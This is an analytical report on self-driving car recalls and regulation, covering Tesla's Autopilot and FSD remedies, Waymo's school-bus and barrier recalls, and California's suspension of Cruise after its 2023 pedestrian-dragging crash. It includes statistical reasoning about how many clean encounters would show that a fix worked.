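Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, stated that the company had decided that a safety defect existed. Federal law required the letter to include that admission.

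Musk had a reasonable argument, since human drivers often roll slowly through empty intersections and Tesla had tried to limit rolling stops to low-risk places. But those limits depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. Rolling through made a detection error more likely to end in a collision, because a full stop gives the car and its driver more time to spot a cyclist the cameras have missed and gives the cyclist time to react.

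The law supports NHTSA's position. A product's design can be a defect even if nothing malfunctions, and the agency can act before anyone has been hurt. So a company cannot avoid a recall by showing that its software worked as designed.

### Waymo's recalls of 2024 and 2025

Waymo filed three recalls between February 2024 and May 2025. It had already updated every affected car before each filing.

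| What the cars hit | Incidents | Vehicles | Date of fix | Date of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | Two collisions with the same truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023; no injuries | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 13 February 2024 |
| Utility pole | One collision in Phoenix on 21 May 2024; no injuries | 672 | Software 29 May to 3 June 2024; new map on all cars by 6 June | 10 June 2024 |
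| Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions from December 2022 to December 2024; no injuries | 1,212 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |

A Waymo car hit a truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, partly in the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the towed truck several minutes later. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict how a vehicle in that position would move. Every car ran the same software, so the second car made the same mistake as the first. The available version of the report is dated 16 February, but NHTSA gives the original filing date as 13 February.

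A Waymo car hit a utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes the crash to a combination of two weaknesses. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the space where the car could drive. Waymo changed both, and it filed the recall four days after the last car received the new map. This shows that a company can file a recall quickly once it has decided that a problem is a defect.

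Waymo took much longer to address collisions with gates and chains. It had already identified them as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The agency initially asked about seven collisions, and Waymo later supplied information about nine more. The last occurred on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the new software, and the company didn't specify which version that car was running. Waymo said the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but didn't claim that it eliminated them.

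Waymo's internal safety board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Going by the dates in the report, the company filed seven working days later, past the five-day limit. It matters more whether Waymo should have filed in 2024, which the report leaves unresolved. Waymo had no duty to file if the collisions were only ordinary imperfections in a developing product, but if they already amounted to a safety defect when Waymo was fixing them, the deadline had passed months earlier. The recall may partly have been a way to settle the matter with NHTSA.

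### Is a late filing still worth having?

Waymo's cars had received their update by the end of December 2024, so the May 2025 recall itself prevented no collisions with gates. Waymo had no owners to notify and no repairs left to arrange, and its completion rate was 100% before it filed the first quarterly report. By then it had more than 1,500 vehicles on the road (Carrier Management, 2025), so the recall's count of 1,212 reflected the fleet at an earlier date. Waymo similarly said that the notice for its towed-truck recall served to inform the public of an update it had already begun to deploy, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

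Informing the public is still useful. Before Waymo filed the recall, an outsider would have had to piece the problem together from individual crash reports, which may not show the software version. The filing listed the number of collisions, the affected software and the repair dates in one public document. A rival developer could then test whether its own cars recognised a chain across a driveway, and a researcher could look for similar crashes after December 2024. Both could have started months earlier if Waymo had filed when it sent out the fix.

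Once a maker has declared a defect in a filing, it also may not sell vehicles or equipment that still have the defect, or introduce them into interstate commerce. If Waymo went back to software from before November 2024, it would be restoring a defect it had declared. If a company had never reported a patch, it could later reverse the change without anyone outside noticing.

The filing also lets NHTSA open a recall query, which it can do only after a maker has filed a recall. If Waymo's cars kept driving into gates, NHTSA could compare the new collisions with the company's description of the problem and its remedy. Without a recall, the agency would have to start by showing that a defect might exist.

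A recall only helps with the behaviour that the maker has chosen to describe. NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation in July 2025, citing the utility-pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* says the agency had by then found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one an injury. But the evidence that prompted the investigation also included Waymo cars driving in opposing lanes and entering construction zones. Neither recall covered those problems, and Waymo did not file its recall over freeway construction zones until June 2026.

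## Did the patched cars stop misbehaving?

A recall can update every car without fixing the problem. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025 so that its cars would wait for stopped school buses, yet most of the illegal passes NHTSA has identified happened after that date. Tesla has updated nearly 99% of the two million cars in its Autopilot recall, but within five months of the recall filing, NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

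### Did an update introduce Waymo's fault?

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road (Blad 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where a passing driver can't see them.

Waymo also designed its cars not to block what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo said these two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes misclassified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, even though the bus had its stop arm out and wasn't trying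 to move.

Waymo said this behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the feature for keeping clear of priority vehicles was older. So by the company's account, an update introduced the fault. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses.

The school districts' records suggest that this was only part of the problem. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's schools recorded 19 between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Both periods began before most cars had the August software, though neither total includes a date for every case. The two cities together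 recorded 25 violations by mid-November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, so some of the other 13 may have had a different cause.

The videos also suggest that Waymo's explanation was incomplete. Some cars stopped briefly and then went round the bus, which fits that explanation. Others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms before stopping beside the bus, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Philip Koopman, the engineering professor who commented on Tesla's unrecalled update, says that many of the cars never visibly slowed down. He argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall report therefore doesn't explain the videos. A car that never stops has a different fault from one that stops and leaves too early, so repairing the second fault may not fix the first. Waymo said that its update contained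 other improvements around school buses, but it didn't describe them.

### Austin asks for a halt

NHTSA got involved because of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, paused, and then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side. According to NHTSA, it passed close to children who were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

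A passer-by's phone video revealed the Atlanta case, but Austin tracked violations much more systematically. The school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By late October they had caught Waymo cars illegally passing buses 12 times. On 29 October the district asked the company to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and correct the problem. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release.

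Waymo began installing the repair on 5 November and told the district that day that it had made software updates. It didn't finish until 17 November, and the cameras recorded five more violations in between. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), written by the district's lawyers, describes one in which a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

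The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". They were right about the speed. But the last of the five violations was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the repair on every car, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but not whether the repair worked.

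The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying the updates had meaningfully improved performance. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply with the district's request, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall, but she did not tell the company to stop.

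The district could only fine Waymo or threaten to sue. Tickets cost $300 in Austin and $1,000 in Atlanta, so all 25 violations would have cost Waymo less than $12,000.

On 1 December a Waymo car passed another Austin bus while students were boarding. The district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo had finished its update two weeks earlier, so an incomplete rollout could no longer explain the problem.

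Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. The remedy was the November update, so the recall added no new software. Waymo said it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

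### Violations after the fix

In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses, and the company brought two cars for a four-hour test. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The NTSB lists another on 14 January. Including one on 1 December, Austin had six violations after the repair was complete. Atlanta's total rose from six to nine by the end of January.

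Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures neither confirm nor rule this out. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the update, and there were six in the eight weeks after it, or about 0.7 a week. But those eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, when few school buses run. If the holidays took out three weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations in the remaining five. Even without any improvement, there would be six or fewer about 31% of the time by chance. Waymo had also just expanded its service area in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting more buses.

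NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. That is nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its first investigation came after 17 November 2025. The agency will also try to find out what caused the later incidents.

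This is strong evidence that the update didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's fleet also grew, and more people were looking out for violations after the publicity, so the count could have risen even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

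Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, its later software may have fixed the problem that the November update did not. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many school buses have no camera. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The lack of citations is encouraging, but Waymo could make a much better case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how often they passed one.

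### Are human drivers worse?

Waymo has defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the cases at issue had involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars were safer around buses than human drivers. Human drivers often break this law. Austin's schools had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, 24 of them to Waymo.

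Koopman instead divides violations by the number of vehicles. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates roughly one per 100 human drivers. This is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi may be on the road for most of the day and will meet many more school buses than a private car. A fair comparison would use violations per school bus encounter, which neither side has published.

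The district's assistant police chief made a better argument, that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. A ticket usually makes a person drive more carefully, at least around buses. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a ticket to one car is a warning about all of them. The company had received a dozen tickets by the end of October and responded quickly, but the violations continued.

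Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could prove that the fix worked. It could have avoided known bus routes at school times, or made its cars wait for every stopped school bus, regardless of the bus's lights. Waymo also says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is true, the school district can learn very little from it, because stopped buses make up a tiny part of all driving. Keeping every robotaxi in Austin off the road for eight hours a day would have been a heavy restriction for a problem that had injured nobody. Koopman's narrower measures would have restricted Waymo much less, and the violation on 1 December gave it a good reason to adopt them.

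### The car that stopped and asked

A car can break the law even when its repaired software works as intended. On 12 January 2026, one did so after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's query about a bus's signals.

According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was travelling towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars passed the bus before the Waymo car sent its query to the agent, and another passed before the agent replied. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

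The November update was supposed to stop cars from leaving a bus too early to get out of its way. On 12 January the car apparently did not make that mistake, since it asked a human agent a question and waited until the agent gave a wrong answer. Software that recognised the flashing lights could have made the question unnecessary. But once the car had asked, the outcome depended on what the agent could see, how much time and training the agent had, and whether Waymo let the car act on a single answer.

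A company can also address some of this with software. It could require a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus, or show the agent a longer video clip. It could also follow Koopman's suggestion and have the car wait for any stopped school bus without asking an agent, although its cars would then sometimes get stuck behind empty, parked buses. But these changes would be to Waymo's remote assistance, which the recall report doesn't mention. NHTSA had already asked about it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, including when either the car or an agent could decide to pass a stopped bus.

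The NTSB had published only a preliminary account and was still looking for the probable cause when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran its story, so the headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), was wrong. The agent did give a wrong answer, but the investigators also have to consider why the car needed an answer from the agent and why one wrong answer was enough for it to pass the bus illegally.

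### How many clean encounters would show that a fix worked?

Suppose a car illegally passes one in every 500 stopped buses it meets before a fix. After the fix, the company watches some encounters and sees no violations. The fix may have worked, or the company may have seen none by chance.

If the fix did nothing, the chance of getting through one encounter without a violation is still 499 in 500. The chance of getting through *n* encounters is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

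(1 − 1/500)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/500)

If the patched cars still failed in one of every 500 encounters on average, they would have an 82% chance of completing 100 encounters without a failure, so a clean run of that length is almost no evidence that the patch worked. The chance falls to 37% for 500 encounters and to e⁻³, or about 5%, for 1,500. Researchers conventionally stop treating chance as a likely explanation at about the 5% level. By what statisticians call the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in *N* at that level takes about 3*N* trials without a failure.

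If there are some violations after the fix, the company needs more encounters to show that the rate has fallen at all.

| Violations seen after the fix | Encounters needed to rule out the old rate of 1 in 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,500 |
| 1 | About 2,370 |
| 2 | About 3,150 |
| 6 | About 5,920 |

Neither a single violation after a repair nor a month without one is enough to show whether the repair helped. The four-hour test in the Austin car park, with two cars and seven buses, could have helped engineers identify which lights confused the cars, but it was too small to show that a rare fault had gone.

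A clean run of 1,500 encounters makes the old rate unlikely, but if the fix had only halved that rate, to one in 1,000, the cars would still have a 22% chance of a clean run. Ruling out the halved rate would take about 3,000 clean encounters. If the true rate before the fix was one in 5,000, both runs would need to be ten times longer.

The calculation assumes that someone notices every violation. If the company or the cameras miss half of them, it takes twice as many encounters to reach the same confidence. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and similar to those that led to violations before. Stopping correctly for a thousand buses in plain view on a quiet street is weak evidence that the cars will stop for a bus seen from a side road, as the one in Atlanta was.

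Even so, if Waymo's cars really handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, the fleet could reach 1,500 in a few school days. The company could have tested the repaired software on closed roads and with safety drivers, then reported the results from ordinary service within weeks. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus and the software version in each incident. A proper calculation needs this data, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published it.

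### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot requires the driver to supervise the car throughout, so a remedy has to change drivers' behavior as well as the software. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. Among the remaining 467, it found at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part.

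Misuse here mostly meant inattention. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) that drivers trusted Autopilot too much because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, and that its checks on their attention were too weak.

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it said that it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

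- A new way of switching on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. Normally, a driver who nudges the wheel can cancel the automatic steering without cancelling the cruise control, and may not realise that the car is no longer steering itself. With the single pull, the nudge cancels both, and the car slows down enough for the driver to notice.
- Stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
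- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week ban from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA was concerned that drivers could use Autopilot off the highway. Tesla chose a cautious remedy that monitored those drivers more closely but still let them use Autopilot there.

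The single-pull setting was an even weaker fix. In cars that received the remedy as an update, it was off by default, and owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on. They could turn it off again just as easily, and NHTSA's testers changed it while driving. Drivers who don't know that the automatic steering can turn off while cruise control stays on have little reason to look for a setting that prevents this.

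### Twenty crashes and a covered camera

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, which it announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, and they fell into the same three groups as the earlier crashes.

| Type of crash | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
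|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions are almost identical. If the single pull had largely solved the problem of accidentally cancelled steering, for instance, those crashes should have become a smaller share of the total. But with only 20 crashes, one or two more or fewer would change the percentages considerably. The table also can't show whether crashes became rarer overall, because that depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage, separated into cars with and without the remedy, so it could make the comparison.

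NHTSA's engineers also tested the warnings directly, with the cabin camera obscured, and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The new software's larger warnings may still have been easier to read. This was a preliminary test of one condition, and the new software may well do better when the camera can see the driver. But inattentive drivers may cover the camera, and Tesla's rules for banning drivers depended on whether a car had a working cabin camera.

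The agency had two further concerns. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks after releasing them, so the remedy NHTSA was evaluating was no longer quite the one Tesla had first installed. Tesla had also sent out updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes, both problems that NHTSA had raised with the company beforehand. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall and how many crashes they had prevented, much as it had asked about the emergency-light update in 2021.

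### What a completion rate measures

By the end of the first quarter of 2024, Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 89.7%. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require owners to visit a garage could come close to that rate. Still, 23,728 cars remained without the remedy, and Tesla had updated only 1,858 cars in the last three months of 2025.

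A remedy can only help the cars that have it, but the completion rate counts every car that received the update, even if its owner never switched on the single pull. Waymo had reached 100% completion before it filed its school bus recall, and its cars still kept passing school buses.

The two recalls also differ in what a better remedy would require. Waymo owns its cars and can change how all of them behave, so it needs to find the remaining causes and test the repair around enough buses. Tesla has to influence about two million drivers, some of whom want fewer warnings. It could have made the single pull compulsory or limited Autopilot to highways, but many owners would have felt they were losing something they had paid for. That may be why Tesla chose a reversible setting, but it doesn't make the setting effective.

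### Full Self-Driving after its recall

Tesla's February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta addressed how the car itself drove. It covered about 363,000 vehicles and followed the January meetings at which NHTSA had asked Tesla to file a recall. The system could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign, enter an intersection on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond poorly to a change in the speed limit. Tesla again disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to send out an update.

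In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Some of these problems resemble those in the 2023 recall, which also involved breaking traffic laws at intersections. But the new reports don't establish that the 2023 update failed, because Tesla had since replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on video.

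A company that makes such a change can't rely on evidence gathered from the old version. Even if Tesla had shown in 2023 that its cars handled thousands of yellow lights properly, it would have had to show this again for the new system. Waymo's August 2025 release was a much smaller change, to the way its cars predict what others will do, but it still made them drive away from school buses they had stopped for.

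## Why did California suspend Cruise, and what followed?

Waymo and Tesla kept their cars in service while they tried to fix them, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, had to take its driverless cars off the state's roads and never got the permits back. Three weeks before the suspension, one of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and the DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose this.

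### The fleet cut of August 2023

Cruise had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed it to sell rides around the clock. According to the California State Assembly paper, within days Cruise cars had frozen at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the collision injured a passenger in the Cruise car.

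The DMV couldn't yet order a partial restriction, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. This was quick and needed no hearing. San Francisco could expect roughly half as many blocked fire engines, but the software hadn't changed, so each remaining car was as likely as before to stop in the wrong place. By the start of October, Cruise had arranged to meet the DMV's director to discuss expanding again.

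### The crash

After the suspension, Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports in January, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

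| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
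| −0.25 | The Cruise system sends its first braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The Cruise car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

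### Could the car have missed her?

Cruise said that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent concluded, a little more cautiously, that the collision might not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car would have missed her completely if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras.

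A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake, and the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart. But a computer doesn't need two seconds to react, and robotaxi companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust their cars. Cruise's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for how such a collision might affect its own route.

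Koopman also criticises how the car approached the crosswalk. It accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks the car may still have broken a California law that requires drivers to take care around people in crosswalks, including slowing down where necessary. A lower speed would also have given it more time when she was thrown back into its path.

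### Why did it move again?

Cruise's software responded to a collision based partly on where the car had been hit. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision.

The system estimated where the impact had occurred from what it had been tracking just beforehand. Because the woman was lying so low and so close to the car, its lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. From this incomplete track, the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

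The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even after that mistake. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The weakness was in the car's design, which let it move after hitting someone without first establishing where that person was. Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction that could have contributed. The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras the whole time. The car stopped only because her body held back a wheel and the system treated the uneven wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

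Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving. He suspects that Cruise designed it to move so readily because the city had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. Whether or not he is right, clearing the road quickly is helpful after a minor collision but very dangerous if someone is under the car.

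### What did Cruise tell the regulators?

An engineer reported the dragging in an internal chat at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October. More than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise began briefing officials that morning. In notes for the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue".

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. The engineer presenting it had a poor internet connection at home, and the video kept freezing during the NHTSA meeting. By some accounts, he paused it after the first impact and forgot to restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though the company sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later.

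Cruise and the DMV disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting an hour later. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled playing the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. Cruise searched the presenter's computer but couldn't settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end.

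The DMV's account is plausible even if Cruise opened the right file. That afternoon the same engineer showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials without technical trouble. The officials noticed the second movement immediately, asked whether the woman was underneath, and had him replay it several times. Two of the Cruise employees present were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". It seems unlikely that all the DMV officials saw the car drag her and asked nothing, though some Cruise staff suggested they had looked away in shock.

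Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the Standing General Order calls for details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved it. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise told journalists the same thing well into the afternoon of 3 October, although senior communications staff knew by then that it was false.

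The DMV eventually heard about the second movement from another government agency. The department asked Cruise for the footage on 10 October, received it on 13 October, and three days later accused the company of misleading the department.

### The grounds for suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. It gave two reasons for each suspension, one about the cars and one about the company's honesty or openness.

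One ground for the suspensions was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after a crash involving a pedestrian. California DMV (2023) acknowledged in its order on the testing permit that the car in the crash had been operating under Cruise's other permit. It suspended testing too because it was concerned that Cruise's driverless test cars had the same weakness.

The other ground was that Cruise had failed on 3 October to disclose the pullover. The DMV wrote that this omission "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" the cars' safety. In its public statement on the deployment permit, the DMV went further and cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

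New software could address only the first of these concerns. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and explain why it hadn't shared complete data at the start. The order had no end date, but it allowed Cruise to keep testing with safety drivers. The CPUC then suspended the company's permit to carry passengers, KQED reported.

### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

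Cruise replied that it had proactively shared the full video with its regulators. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, repeated this when he called the DMV's director to try to stop the suspension. Quinn Emanuel said that staff should have described the dragging in every meeting, rather than relying on the video. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

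The firm mainly argued that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide from one agency what it was sending to another on the same day. This is a good reason to doubt that there was a plan from the start, but it doesn't explain why employees stayed silent once they knew the video had failed. Two people told the investigators that a colleague had been relieved the DMV hadn't noticed, and one recalled words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet".

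Quinn Emanuel, whose clients also included GM, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. In November 2024, ten months after the report, Cruise settled a federal criminal case by admitting that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. This admission makes Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent look too generous, at least for the written reports.

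### The pause and the recall

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers had raised the idea of grounding the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for another three weeks. After the DMV's order, Cruise stopped driverless service in its other markets, and later also paused all driving with safety drivers.

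In its *Equipment Recall Report*, dated 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems because of a defect in their collision detection software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* dates the affected software as far back as October 2021, so the flaw may have been on the road for two years before anyone noticed it. Cruise said that with its update, the car would have stayed still after hitting the woman. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise had put the update on its test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service.

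The recall covered only what the car did after a collision. The update didn't address the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might end up back in its lane, which Exponent had called a contributing factor. NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, based on two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance would have been about 5% at the lowest estimated rate and 39% at the highest, so the true rate was probably nearer the high end.

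Vogt was right that such crashes were rare, but their rarity made the repair very hard to check on the road. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed at least 30 million miles without a similar crash to rule out even the highest rate in its range. It could test the update much faster by recreating the collision in simulation or with dummies on a closed track. But those tests would cover only the situations its engineers thought of, and they hadn't foreseen this crash.

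### Penalties and departures

Cruise paid three penalties, all for what it had told the authorities or left out.

| Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | False report to NHTSA | $500,000 |

Cruise originally offered the CPUC $75,000 and more detailed reporting on collisions. The criminal fine also appears in a headline within AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024). The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, less than one day of the savings GM later expected from leaving the robotaxi business. Those savings were more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

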